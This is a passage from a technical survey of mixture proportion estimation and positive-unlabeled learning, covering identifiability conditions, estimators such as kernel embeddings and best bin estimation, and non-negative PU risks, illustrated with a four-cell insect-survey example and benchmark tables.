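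Sanderson and Scott used irreducibility to solve the problem of the surplus mayflies, which are a tenth of the collection but a third of the stream's known insects. Suppose the stream has no novelties and mayflies are easy to tell from other insects. The other insects make up two thirds of the stream and nine tenths of the collection, a ratio of 0.74, so the basic method gives a novel share of 26%. Sanderson and Scott instead estimated each known species' share separately, using only the clean specimens of that species, and attributed the remainder to unknown species. In this example, the shares are one third and two thirds, which leaves nothing for novelties.

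Their method needs the stronger condition that no mixture of the other species, including the unknown ones, contains a portion of the species in question. They consider this reasonable in many applications. In handwriting recognition, for instance, every digit has some examples that nobody could mistake for another digit.

Wei and Varshney (2014), however, call mutual irreducibility restrictive in *Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing Under Contaminated Likelihoods*, and doubt that real distributions, such as those of employees who resign and employees who stay, satisfy it. They point out that it fails for any two Gaussian distributions with different variances. This objection is weaker for novelty detection, which needs irreducibility in only one direction. For two such Gaussians, that condition fails only when the novelties have the larger variance.

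However, irreducibility fails in some real cases. When measuring gamma rays, the clean sample may come from a known radioactive source, and the unknown component is background radiation. Zhu and colleagues explain that the background usually covers a wider range of energies than the source, so no energy is free of it. Any method that assumes irreducibility then underestimates the share of background, however long the detector runs.

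## 2013–2018: Estimators of the proportion and the conditions for a convergence rate

The 2010 estimate of π* converges for every pair of distributions, but it is of little practical use to a surveyor. Computing it requires searching through ever richer sets of detectors, which takes too long, and Corollary 10 of the same paper rules out a universal rate of convergence. Researchers later found a stronger condition that gives a rate, and built several estimators that an ordinary computer can run. Most of their papers estimate the nominal weight 1 − π instead of π, which does not change the size of the error.

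### A region without novelties

Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained a convergence rate by strengthening irreducibility to require that the support of P0 is not contained in the support of P1. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set with probability 1. Under this condition, some region has positive probability under P0 and zero under P1. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, call such a region an anchor set, after the "anchor words" in models of text, which occur in only one topic. In the four-cell example, cell 1 is an anchor set.

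Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues state the theorem in full. If an anchor set exists, there is a constant C such that, for large enough samples, the 2010 estimate π̂ satisfies

|π̂ − π| < C · [√(ln m / m) + √(ln n / n)]

with probability at least 1 − 2/m − 2/n. The sets of detectors must include one that passes only specimens from the anchor set, but they no longer have to become richer as the samples grow. For numerical measurements, it is enough to consider every detector that passes the specimens inside some ball and flags the rest.

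The condition helps because the ratio PX(A)/P0(A) is exactly 1 − π on an anchor set A, so the only error comes from sampling. If the surveyor knew that cell 1 was an anchor set, she could estimate π with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points from 10,000 specimens in each sample, or about 0.24 points from a million in each.

Irreducibility alone allows novelties in every region, which biases every region's estimate. Suppose ordinary measurements follow N(0, 1), novelties follow N(0.5, 1), and π = 0.2. As with N(2, 1), the novelties are irreducible, but there is no anchor set. Even with the exact probabilities, the region containing the lowest 1% of ordinary measurements gives an estimate of 15.3%, and the lowest 0.01% gives 17.5%. To find 100 clean specimens in the region, the surveyor would need 10,000 in the first case and a million in the second, so a hundred times as much data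 only about halves the bias.

Scott's theorem does not contradict Corollary 10, because C depends on the distributions. If cell 1 contained only 0.2% of ordinary insects instead of 20%, the standard error with 10,000 specimens would be about 27 percentage points. A surveyor therefore cannot use the rate to calculate a sample size unless she knows a minimum probability for the anchor set.

### Reading the share from a classifier's ROC curve

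Searching over balls is simpler than searching over increasingly rich sets, but Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that it still takes on the order of N^d steps for N specimens with d measurements each. For 1,000 specimens with ten measurements each, that is about 10^30 steps.

The practical version uses the fact that 1 − π* is the slope of the optimal ROC curve at its right end. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues train a classifier on a fifth of the data to separate the two samples. They use the rest to estimate its ROC curve at a series of thresholds, draw a line from each point to the corner (1, 1), and take the smallest slope as the estimate of 1 − π.

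They also replace the VC margins with exact binomial confidence intervals, which are much narrower. With 10,000 held-out specimens of each kind, the detector that passes only cell 1 gives a lower bound on π of about 13%, compared with 1.2% from the earlier Hoeffding margins. But each binomial interval covers only one threshold, so a strict guarantee would also have to account for choosing among thresholds. The method gives the right answer if the classifier's probabilities are exact, but Ramaswamy and colleagues note that the effect of errors in those probabilities is not well understood.

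### Subtracting the nominal distribution until something breaks

Ramaswamy and colleagues consider it roundabout to estimate a probability for every possible specimen in order to find a single number. Their method tries out different shares of novelties and checks whether each one is possible. If the share is p, the novelty distribution has to be [PX − (1 − p)P0]/p. Writing λ for 1/p turns this into

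λPX − (λ − 1)P0.

As λ grows, the formula subtracts larger multiples of P0. The remainder is a probability distribution up to λ* = 1/π*, beyond which some of its probabilities are negative.

| Candidate share p | λ | Remainder in cells 1 to 4 | Distance to the nearest distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | (0.04, 0.14, 0.34, 0.48) | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0 |
| 16.7% | 6 | (−0.04, 0.06, 0.26, 0.72) | 0.046 |
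| 14.3% | 7 | (−0.08, 0.02, 0.22, 0.84) | 0.093 |

Continuous measurements have no cells to compare, so the method uses kernel mean embeddings. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two specimens are. The embedding of a distribution gives, for every possible specimen, its average similarity to specimens drawn from that distribution. The learner can estimate it from n draws with an error of order 1/√n, however many measurements each specimen has. If the kernel is 1 for two specimens in the same cell and 0 otherwise, the embedding is the list of cell probabilities, and the distances are those in the table.

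For the distance to reveal λ*, it has to rise clearly once λ passes that point. The separability condition ensures this. It requires a function h, of norm at most 1 in the space of functions that the kernel generates, such that

average of h under P1 ≤ (lowest value of h) + β ≤ (average of h under P0) − α,

where the margin α is positive and β is a tolerance. (This α is unrelated to the allowed false alarm rate.) So h is close to its lowest value for novelties and higher, on average, for ordinary specimens. In the four-cell example, h can be 1 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, which gives α = 0.2 and β = 0.

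Under this condition, the distance at λ* + μ is at least αμ/λ* − β. This is because the remainder at λ* + μ is P1 + (μ/λ*)(P1 − P0). The average of h under P1 exceeds the lowest value of h by at most β, and the second term lowers this average by at least αμ/λ*. No probability distribution can have an average below the lowest value of h, and h has norm at most 1, so the distance is at least the shortfall. For the four cells, the bound is 0.04 at λ = 6 and 0.08 at λ = 7, close to the actual distances.

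With finite samples, the learner compares the remainder with weighted averages of all the specimens in both samples. Finding the closest one is a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Sampling noise makes the distance slightly positive even before λ*, so the learner needs a threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the estimate is less sensitive to a threshold on the slope of the distance than to one on the distance itself, since the slope looks almost like a step. The slope never decreases, so their algorithm can find the step by bisection:

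1. Start with the interval from λ = 1 to λ = 10.
2. Compute the distance just below and just above the midpoint, and divide the difference by the gap in λ to get the slope.
3. If the slope exceeds the threshold ν, keep the lower half of the interval; otherwise keep the upper half.
4. Stop when the interval is shorter than 0.04, and return 1/λ as the share of novelties.

With an upper limit of 10, the algorithm never returns a novelty share below 10%. A surveyor who expects a share of 5% would have to raise the limit.

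If separability holds with β = 0 and ν lies between α/(4λ*) and 3α/(4λ*), the error in λ is of order 1/√min(m, n) with high probability. The constants are large, so for the four cells, when the true share is 20%, the theorem guarantees an estimate of at least 15% with 95% confidence only if each sample has roughly 500 million specimens.

The surveyor knows neither α nor λ*, so she must set ν by a rule of thumb. The variant KM1 sets ν to 1/√min(m, n), which eventually falls below the range in the theorem as the samples grow. KM2 sets it to 0.8 times the slope at λ = 1 plus 0.2 times the slope for very large λ. In the four-cell example, this value settles at about 0.028 with unlimited data, just inside the range from 0.01 to 0.03.

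If there is an anchor set, a universal kernel such as the Gaussian kernel satisfies separability with β/α as small as desired. The estimate then converges to the true value, but the theorem gives no specific rate without further assumptions, because α may shrink along with β.

### Likelihoods and divergences

Jain, White and colleagues (2016) wanted to estimate proportions such as the share of a species' proteins that are enzymes. Their method, AlphaMax, introduced in *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, searches for the same breaking point in the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Every nominal weight up to 1 − π* fits the mixture equally well, so with enough data the likelihood is flat up to that point and then falls.

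AlphaMax describes the mixture density as a sum of small bumps and lets each belong partly to the nominal distribution and partly to the novelties. For each nominal weight from 0.01 to 0.99, it divides the bumps to maximize the likelihood of both samples. It then smooths the curve of maximized likelihood against nominal weight and looks for the sharpest bend.

The bend can be hard to see. Suppose the surveyor knows P0 exactly and has 1,000 stream specimens from the four cells. Raising the nominal weight from its true value of 80% to 85% lowers the expected log-likelihood by only about 0.4, well within sampling noise. Raising it to 90% lowers it by 3.3. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that AlphaMax is not guaranteed to converge to the true proportion.

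Du Plessis and Sugiyama (2014) tried to match the mixture with a multiple θ of the nominal distribution alone. They chose θ to minimize the Pearson divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between θP0 and PX. For data in cells, the minimum is at

θ = 1 / Σ [P0(i)² / PX(i)].

In the four-cell example this is 0.88, so the estimate of π is 12%. Elkan and Noto's average converges to the same value. Both methods are exact only if P0 and P1 have disjoint supports, meaning that no kind of specimen can be both ordinary and novel.

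A nominal weight of 0.88 is above the maximum possible value. Du Plessis and colleagues later corrected the bias with penalized divergences, which add a heavy penalty wherever θP0 exceeds PX. If the penalty is infinite and the rest of the divergence is the total amount by which θP0 falls short of PX, the best θ is 0.8, or 1 − π*, the largest value for which θP0 never exceeds PX.

### One score instead of many measurements

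*A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin and Long, 2018) avoids estimating high-dimensional densities. It trains a classifier to separate clean from unlabeled specimens and replaces each specimen with its score, the estimated probability that it comes from the clean sample. Any method for one-dimensional data can then estimate the share from these scores.

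They prove that π* is the same for the exact scores as for the original measurements, because the score depends only on the ratio hX/h0 and the smallest value of that ratio determines π*. Jain and colleagues prove the same result and add that no transformation of the data can increase π*. If a poor classifier gave cells 1 and 2 the same score, the smallest ratio would be 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, and π* would fall from 20% to 16%.

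Lin and Long adapt two one-dimensional methods from multiple testing, where statisticians estimate how many of a large number of hypotheses are true. One subtracts the distribution of clean scores from that of unlabeled scores until the remainder is no longer a valid distribution, much as the kernel method does. The other uses a high threshold t, where G0(t) and GX(t) are the shares of clean and unlabeled scores at or below t, and computes

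[GX(t) − G0(t)] / [1 − G0(t)].

This is the 2010 lower bound on π for a detector that flags every specimen with a score of t or less. The threshold t has to rise as the sample grows, but slowly enough to leave a reasonable number of clean scores above it.

Lin and Long prove that both estimates converge to π* if the classifier's average error shrinks at least as fast as some power of n and the exact scores have bounded densities. The second requirement excludes data like the four body types, where many specimens share a score. Lin and Long give no convergence rate for either estimate.

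### The order of the conditions

Disjoint supports imply that an anchor set exists, since the whole support of P0 is then free of novelties. An anchor set in turn implies irreducibility, but neither implication holds in reverse.

| Condition | Example that meets it but no stronger one | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Cells 1 to 3 ordinary, cell 4 novel | Elkan and Noto's average and the plain Pearson method converge to π |
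| Anchor set | The four-cell example | The 2010 estimate converges to π at a known rate |
| Irreducibility | N(0, 1) ordinary, N(2, 1) novel | The 2010 estimate converges to π, without a general rate |
| None of these | N(0, 1) ordinary, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 novel | The 2010 estimate converges to π*, which is below π |

Assuming an anchor set is plausible when some ordinary specimens cannot be mistaken for novelties. But with continuous measurements, no finite sample can distinguish a region without novelties from one where they are extremely rare. For the case in the last row, correcting the estimate requires outside information about the novelties.

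Sanderson and Scott show that even irreducibility is unnecessary if the learner has labeled samples from both P0 and P1 and the two distributions differ. The learner computes the minimal shares for PX and P1 relative to P0, then divides the first by the second. For the novelty distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3), this gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the true share. Conditions such as irreducibility therefore compensate for the lack of a labeled sample of novelties.

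### Five estimators on six data sets

Ramaswamy and colleagues compared their two variants with AlphaMax, the ROC method, and Elkan and Noto's method. They took six two-class data sets, used part of one class as the clean sample, and mixed the rest of that class with the other to form the unlabeled sample. By varying that part and swapping the classes, they got six problems from each data set, and drew five random samples for each problem. The table shows the average absolute error in the estimated proportion. The two samples together contain 3,200 specimens unless stated otherwise.

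| Data set | KM1 | KM2 | AlphaMax | ROC | Elkan and Noto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waveform | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.079 | 0.045 | 0.102 |
| mushroom | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| pageblocks | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.084 | 0.047 |
| shuttle | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| spambase | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.129 |
| digits | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.085 |
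| Average, 3,200 specimens | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.071 |
| Average, 400 specimens | 0.122 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.119 |

With 3,200 data points, one of the kernel variants had the lowest error on every data set except mushroom. With 400, the differences were smaller, and Elkan and Noto's method was the best on pageblocks and shuttle. An error proportional to 1/√n would fall by a factor of 2.8 between 400 and 3,200 data points. The errors of both kernel variants and the ROC method fell by more than that, but the error of Elkan and Noto's method fell by a factor of only 1.7, as expected of a method with a bias that more data cannot remove.

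The results are weak evidence about rare novelties, because the unseen class made up about 13% to 97% of the unlabeled sample. An average error of three percentage points would be serious in a stream where 5% of the insects are novel. Best bin estimation (2021), which estimates the unseen class's share from a neural network's highest scores, later had smaller errors than KM2 and AlphaMax on image data.

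### Two noisy classes

Proportion estimates are also useful when neither sample is clean. In the detector that records neutrons and gamma rays, the two samples come from

P̃0 = (1 − π0)P0 + π0P1 and P̃1 = (1 − π1)P1 + π1P0.

Training on these samples as if they were clean preserves the ranking of the specimens but distorts the error rates. If π0 = 0.1 and π1 = 0.25, a classifier that misclassifies 5% of each true class will appear to misclassify 14% of the first sample and 27.5% of the second, because many of its correct answers disagree with wrong labels.

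In 2013, Scott, Blanchard and Handy reduced the problem to two proportion problems of the usual kind. If π0 + π1 is below 1, each noisy distribution is also a mixture of one pure distribution and the other noisy one:

P̃0 = (1 − a)P0 + aP̃1, where a = π0/(1 − π1),

P̃1 = (1 − b)P1 + bP̃0, where b = π1/(1 − π0).

To estimate a, the learner treats the second noisy sample as the known component and the first as the mixture. To estimate b, it swaps them. The original shares are then

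π0 = a(1 − b)/(1 − ab) and π1 = b(1 − a)/(1 − ab).

In the example, a is 0.133 and b is 0.278, from which we recover 0.1 and 0.25. Identifying a requires that P0 contain no portion of P̃1, which Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues show is equivalent to P0 containing no portion of P1. Identifying b likewise requires that P1 contain no portion of P0, so the two distributions must be mutually irreducible.

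With the two shares, the learner can correct the error rates or train a classifier that minimizes the true probability of error. For the second purpose, both shares have to be below one half. The learner gives mistakes on the first noisy sample the weight

w = (½ − π0)/(1 − π0 − π1)

and mistakes on the second the weight 1 − w. In the example, w is about 0.62.

The convergence rate matters because the learner has to estimate w. Support vector machines and similar methods include a penalty that keeps the classifier's scores small, and the learner relaxes it as the data accumulate. Larger scores magnify the effect of any error in w. If both classes have anchor sets, the error in w shrinks at a known rate, so the learner can relax the penalty slowly enough for the classifier to approach the lowest possible error. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues also prove a version of this result that needs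 only mutual irreducibility, for losses that never increase when the learner caps the scores at a fixed size, including the hinge loss of standard support vector machines.

In tests on simulated waveforms (1,000 examples per class) and handwritten 3s and 8s (2,000 per class), the ROC method estimated all eight noise proportions to within 3.3 percentage points. An alternative that used the extreme values of the classifier's probabilities was off by as much as 19 points, although other researchers reported better results for it with different classifiers.

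The radiation detector experiment used the time each particle took to arrive to form two noisy samples of 3,000 pulses. The ROC method estimated that 1% of the gamma-ray sample were neutrons and 6.4% of the neutron sample were gamma rays. The true shares are unknown, but the estimates agree with the physics, since stray neutrons are rarer than stray gamma rays. The alternative method put the two shares in the opposite order.

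## 2014–2025: Classifiers trained on positive and unlabeled data

With an estimate of π, the surveyor can judge whether each specimen is more likely to be ordinary or novel, which the 2010 detector does not determine. Since 2014, researchers in PU learning have trained neural networks to make this judgment by minimizing the total error, πR1 + (1 − π)R0, instead of the miss rate R1 at a fixed false alarm rate R0.

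### A threshold that depends on π

A specimen x is more likely novel than ordinary if πh1(x) is greater than (1 − π)h0(x). Adding (1 − π)h0(x) to both sides turns the left side into the mixture density. The rule with the lowest total error therefore flags x when

hX(x)/h0(x) > 2(1 − π).

The learner can estimate the ratio on the left from its two samples. It can also use the clean sample to set the threshold for a fixed false alarm rate, but the samples alone do not determine 2(1 − π).

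The table splits each cell of the four-cell mixture into its ordinary and novel parts under two descriptions of the same data.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, if π = 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Novel, if π = 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary, if π = 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Novel, if π = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the surveyor should flag only cell 4 whether π is 0.2 or 0.4, although her error is 8% in the first case and 28% in the second. The decision changes only if π exceeds 0.54. If a missed novelty is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1.5(1 − π), and the two descriptions lead to different decisions. She should still flag only cell 4 if π is 0.2, but she should also flag cell 3 if π is 0.4, because twice 0.16 is more than 0.30.

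When novelties are rare, this rule flags a specimen only on strong evidence. At π = 0.05, the specimen must be at least 19 times as likely among novelties as among ordinary insects.

### Rewriting the loss on the missing class

A network gives each specimen a score, which is higher the more ordinary the specimen looks. Training requires a loss that changes smoothly with this score. Let ℓ0(x) be the loss if x is ordinary and ℓ1(x) the loss if it is novel, and let E0, E1 and EX be averages under P0, P1 and PX. The risk, or average loss, is

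(1 − π)E0[ℓ0] + πE1[ℓ1].

The learner cannot compute the second term directly, because it has no labeled novelties. But the mixture formula gives πP1 = PX − (1 − π)P0, so the risk is also

(1 − π)E0[ℓ0] + {EX[ℓ1] − (1 − π)E0[ℓ1]}.

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama published a first version of the unbiased PU risk in 2014 and a more general one in 2015. This estimate treats every unlabeled specimen as novel and then subtracts the loss that the ordinary ones among them contribute. Denis had used the same subtraction for probabilities in 1998. The estimate uses sample averages in place of population averages, and its expected value for any fixed classifier is the true risk.

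The 2014 version requires ℓ0 and ℓ1 to add up to 1 for every specimen. The risk then simplifies to

2(1 − π)E0[ℓ0] + EX[ℓ1] − (1 − π),

which is the error formula behind the 2002 rule with smooth losses in place of counts. A learner can minimize it by separating clean from unlabeled specimens with suitable weights. No convex loss meets this requirement, however, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. The 2015 version allows some convex losses, such as the logistic loss, which guarantee the best solution for models that are linear in their parameters.

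Unlabeled data can even be worth more than labeled novelties. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a result that compares error bounds for the two kinds of training. For a sufficiently simple set of classifiers, the bound for PU learning is lower than the bound for training with N labeled novelties if

(1 − π)/√m + 1/√n < π/√N.

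With π = 0.2 and 10,000 specimens in each sample, this holds for any N up to 123. The comparison assumes that the learner knows π.

### Estimates below zero

The expression in braces equals πE1[ℓ1], which cannot be negative, but its sample estimate can be. A large network can memorize its training data, giving every clean specimen a very high score and every unlabeled specimen a very low one, even though most of the unlabeled specimens are ordinary. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and π = 0.2, the sample values of E0[ℓ0] and EX[ℓ1] are then close to 0 and that of E0[ℓ1] is close to 1, so the estimated risk is about −0.8. With an unbounded loss, the estimate can fall without limit. The network may be useless in a new survey, because labeling ordinary stream insects as novel lowered its estimated risk during training.

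Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated overfitting in positive-unlabeled (PU) learning on images of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the positive class. They trained a network on 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. For comparison, they also trained a network on labels from both classes, using 100 even and 50 odd digits. The network had about 500 parameters for each of these 150 labeled digits. In PU training, the unbiased PU risk on the training data kept falling and became negative. On test data, the PU-trained network started with a lower risk than the network trained on both classes but ended with a higher one. A linear model trained in the same way did not have this problem.

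Their non-negative risk replaces the expression in braces with zero whenever its estimate is negative:

(1 − π)Ê0[ℓ0] + max{0, ÊX[ℓ1] − (1 − π)Ê0[ℓ1]}.

The network learns from small batches of specimens. If the expression is zero or more in a batch, the algorithm takes an ordinary training step to lower the whole risk. If the expression is negative, the algorithm takes a step to raise it, which partly undoes the memorization. The user can allow slightly negative values, since a single batch is noisy, and can also shorten the corrective steps. In the digit experiment, the corrected risk gave the lowest test risk of the three methods at the end of training.

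The correction can only raise the estimate, so it introduces an upward bias. For a fixed classifier with some loss on novelties, this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow. Kiryo and colleagues also prove that the corrected risk has an error bound of the same order as the unbiased one. With bounded linear models, for example, the excess risk falls as (1 − π)/√m + 1/√n.

Their bound on the probability of a negative estimate omits a factor of π, which matters when novelties are rare. For a detector with a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 10% each, evaluated by counting errors in samples of 1,000 specimens each, the expression in braces is negative in about 10% of such samples at π = 0.2 and in about 36% at π = 0.05. A negative value is therefore not always a sign of memorization, and when novelties are rare, the samples must be larger before the correction stops affecting good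 detectors.

*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) argues that minimizing either risk penalizes mistakes on the missing class too little. A classifier trained this way would tend to label too many novelties as normal.

### The purest bin of scores

Both risks need a value for π. The kernel estimators of 2016 are slow on large samples and inaccurate on images, so Garg, Wu and colleagues developed an estimator that uses a network's scores in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021). It takes a classifier trained to separate clean from unlabeled specimens and scores held-out specimens of both kinds. Let q̂0(c) and q̂X(c) be the shares of held-out clean and unlabeled specimens that score at least c. As in the 2010 lower bound on π, the ratio q̂X(c)/q̂0(c) estimates 1 − π but is too high if any novelties score at least c, so the method looks for a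 c that makes the ratio low.

The lowest ratio in the samples may be low only by chance, because few specimens have very high scores. Best bin estimation therefore chooses the threshold c that minimizes an upper confidence bound,

[q̂X(c) + (1 + γ)(√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2m)))] / q̂0(c),

where m and n are now the numbers of held-out specimens and γ is a small positive constant. It then reports the plain ratio at that threshold. The 2010 bound includes the margins in the reported value, so it is more cautious.

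Suppose the scores rank the four cells correctly, with cell 1 the most ordinary. For δ = 0.05 and 10,000 held-out specimens of each kind, the method chooses the bin that contains cells 1 and 2, which gives a ratio of 0.84 and an estimate of 16% for π. With 100,000 of each, there are enough specimens for it to choose the bin that contains only cell 1, which gives the correct estimate of 20%. These figures ignore sampling noise in the observed shares.

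Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported ratio differs from the lowest true ratio by at most

(C/q0(c*)) · [√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(4/δ)/m)],

where C is a constant and c* is the threshold with the lowest true ratio. Each sample must contain at least 2 ln(4/δ)/q0(c*) specimens. The lowest ratio equals 1 − π if the top bin is pure, meaning that it contains some ordinary specimens and no novelties. Otherwise, it can exceed 1 − π by up to π times the share of novelties in the bin divided by the share of ordinary specimens in it. If the bin contains 20% of the ordinary insects and 1% of the novelties, the estimate of π falls from 20% to about 19%.

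A pure bin is an anchor set identified by the classifier, so the condition is at least as strong as the existence of an anchor set. It does not, however, require the classifier's probabilities to be accurate. In image experiments where the true classes were known, Garg and colleagues found that the top bin was reasonably pure, but its purity declined if they kept training the network to separate clean from unlabeled images.

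### Discarding the specimens that look ordinary

The purity declines because the network gradually memorizes ordinary unlabeled specimens as novel. The second method of Garg and colleagues tries to remove these specimens from the training data. Given a value for π, each pass through the data has three steps:

1. Rank the unlabeled specimens by how ordinary they look to the current network.
2. Discard the fraction 1 − π that looks most ordinary.
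3. Train the network to separate the clean specimens from the remaining unlabeled ones.

The discarded specimens return to the pool before the next pass, so the network can correct earlier mistakes. With 10,000 stream specimens and π = 0.2, it trains on the 2,000 that look most novel. This works because networks tend to learn the broad difference between the classes before they memorize individual specimens. Garg and colleagues call the training objective conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR) and show that no step of the procedure can increase the objective's value over the whole population.

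The full algorithm, (TED)ⁿ, alternates between the two methods. After an initial phase of standard training, it estimates π from held-out specimens before each pass and uses the estimate to decide how many specimens to discard. A better network gives a purer top bin, which improves the estimate, and a better estimate leaves fewer ordinary specimens among the presumed novelties. Without the initial phase, the algorithm would often discard almost everything, because early estimates of 1 − π are often close to 1.

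The next table gives results for image and text data in which half of the unlabeled items were positive. CIFAR contains small color photographs, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and IMDb contains film reviews. The first two columns of numbers show the absolute error in the estimated proportion of positives, and the others show classification accuracy in percent. (TED)ⁿ had to estimate the proportion, but the other three classifiers were given the true value.

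| Data and network | Error, (TED)ⁿ | Error, best bin alone | Accuracy, (TED)ⁿ | Accuracy, CVIR | Accuracy, non-negative risk | Accuracy, unbiased risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, two groups of classes, ResNet | 0.026 | 0.091 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR, two groups, convolutional | 0.042 | 0.037 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR, two groups, perceptron | 0.225 | 0.177 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
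| CIFAR, dogs and cats, ResNet | 0.078 | 0.176 | 75.2 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR, dogs and cats, convolutional | 0.066 | 0.128 | 73.0 | 71.7 | 67.9 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, two groups of digits, perceptron | 0.024 | 0.032 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 95.2 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s, perceptron | 0.003 | 0.023 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| IMDb, BERT | 0.008 | 0.011 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.9 |

The comparison favors the unbiased risk and the best bin method on its own, because Garg and colleagues stopped training for both at the point of highest accuracy on labeled test data, which a real learner would not have. Even so, (TED)ⁿ was more accurate than both PU risks in seven of the eight rows. The kernel estimator KM2 had an error of 0.168 on the two groups of CIFAR classes and 0.331 on dogs and cats, but it did about as well as best bin estimation on the digits.

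With the perceptron on CIFAR, the (TED)ⁿ estimate was off by 0.225 when the true share was one half, which shows how much the estimate depends on the classifier. These tests also provide little evidence about streams where novelties are rare.

### If the proportion is wrong

The unbiased risk shows how much a wrong value of π can cost. A learner that uses π̂ instead of π gives false alarms the weight 2(1 − π̂) instead of 2(1 − π). If f̂ minimizes the resulting criterion and f* minimizes the true error, then

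err(f̂) − err(f*) ≤ 2|π̂ − π| · |R0(f̂) − R0(f*)|.

The excess error is therefore at most twice the error in π, and it is zero if both values of π lead to the same false alarm rate. In the four-cell example with a true share of 0.2, the excess error rises in steps.

| Value used for π | Cells flagged | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.54 | 4 | 8% |
| 0.54 to 0.57 | 3 and 4 | 42% |
| 0.57 to 0.60 | 2, 3 and 4 | 64% |
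| Above 0.60 | all | 80% |

An estimate that is too low does no harm here, but it can when irreducibility fails. If the true share is 0.6, the samples are the same, and an accurate estimator of π* still returns 0.2. The surveyor then flags only cell 4 and has an error of 48%, while flagging everything would give 40%.

She also cannot find π by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest estimated risk. At π = 0, a classifier that passes every specimen has an estimated risk of zero, so this search always favors the conclusion that there are no novelties. In *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) give this as a reason to seek a training method that does not take π as an input.

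### Training without a proportion

Their method trains a network Φ(x) to estimate the probability that x is ordinary. If these probabilities are right, then weighting each stream specimen by Φ(x) makes the stream look like the clean collection. By Bayes' rule, the nominal density is

h0(x) = Φ*(x)hX(x) / EX[Φ*],

where Φ* is the true probability. For any other Φ, the same formula gives an approximation to h0. The method minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Up to a constant, this divergence equals

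ln EX[Φ] − E0[ln Φ].

The learner can estimate both averages from its samples, and the quantity does not include π. The learner can also compute this quantity on held-out data to decide when to stop training and how large a network to use.

But multiplying Φ by a constant does not change the loss, so the loss determines only the relative sizes of the probabilities. To fix the scale, Chen and colleagues set the largest value of Φ to 1. They assume that some set of specimens with positive nominal probability is certain to be ordinary, which amounts to assuming an anchor set. They describe this assumption as a strong variant of irreducibility.

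For the four cells, the method gives probabilities of 1, 0.92, 0.87 and 0. Their average over the stream is 0.8, so the assumption implicitly sets π to 0.2. If the true share were 0.4, the correct probabilities would be 0.75, 0.69, 0.65 and 0, but the method would return the same values, so it avoids a separate estimation step without solving the problem of identifying π.

A flexible network trained with few clean specimens may learn to give high probabilities only to insects that closely resemble them. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues blend a random clean specimen with a random unlabeled one, and penalize the network if its output for the blend is far from the corresponding mix of 1 and its output for the unlabeled specimen.

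If the model can represent the true probabilities, the method converges to them as the samples grow and the penalty shrinks. A second theorem allows small violations of the assumptions. Suppose the highest probability of being ordinary is only 1 − ε on a set of positive nominal probability, and the density of the clean sample lies between c1 and c2 times the true nominal density. With unlimited data and no penalty, the misclassification rate then exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most

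max{c2/c1 − 1, 1 − c1(1 − ε)/c2}.

The bound is ε when the clean sample is unbiased. If mayflies make up a tenth of the insects in a collection instead of a third, c1 is 0.3 and c2 is 1.35, so the bound is 3.5 and gives no information.

On three benchmark data sets, Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy for their method than for the unbiased and non-negative risks in almost every test. Both risks used KM2's estimate of the proportion π. When given the true proportion, the non-negative risk improved but remained slightly behind, so much of its disadvantage came from errors in the estimate.

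### Stable and multi-class risks in 2025

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, replace the subtraction that causes negative estimates. They compare each sample's average loss with the value it would have for a perfect classifier. For PU learning with a loss where ℓ0 + ℓ1 = 1, their objective reduces to

2w0 · E0[ℓ0] + 2wX · |EX[ℓ0] − π|,

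where w0 and wX are the weights of the two samples. If we count errors instead of using a smooth loss, E0[ℓ0] is the false alarm rate and EX[ℓ0] is the flagged share of the stream. The network therefore has to pass the clean specimens and flag a fraction π of the stream. The objective cannot be negative, and it is zero for a perfect classifier.

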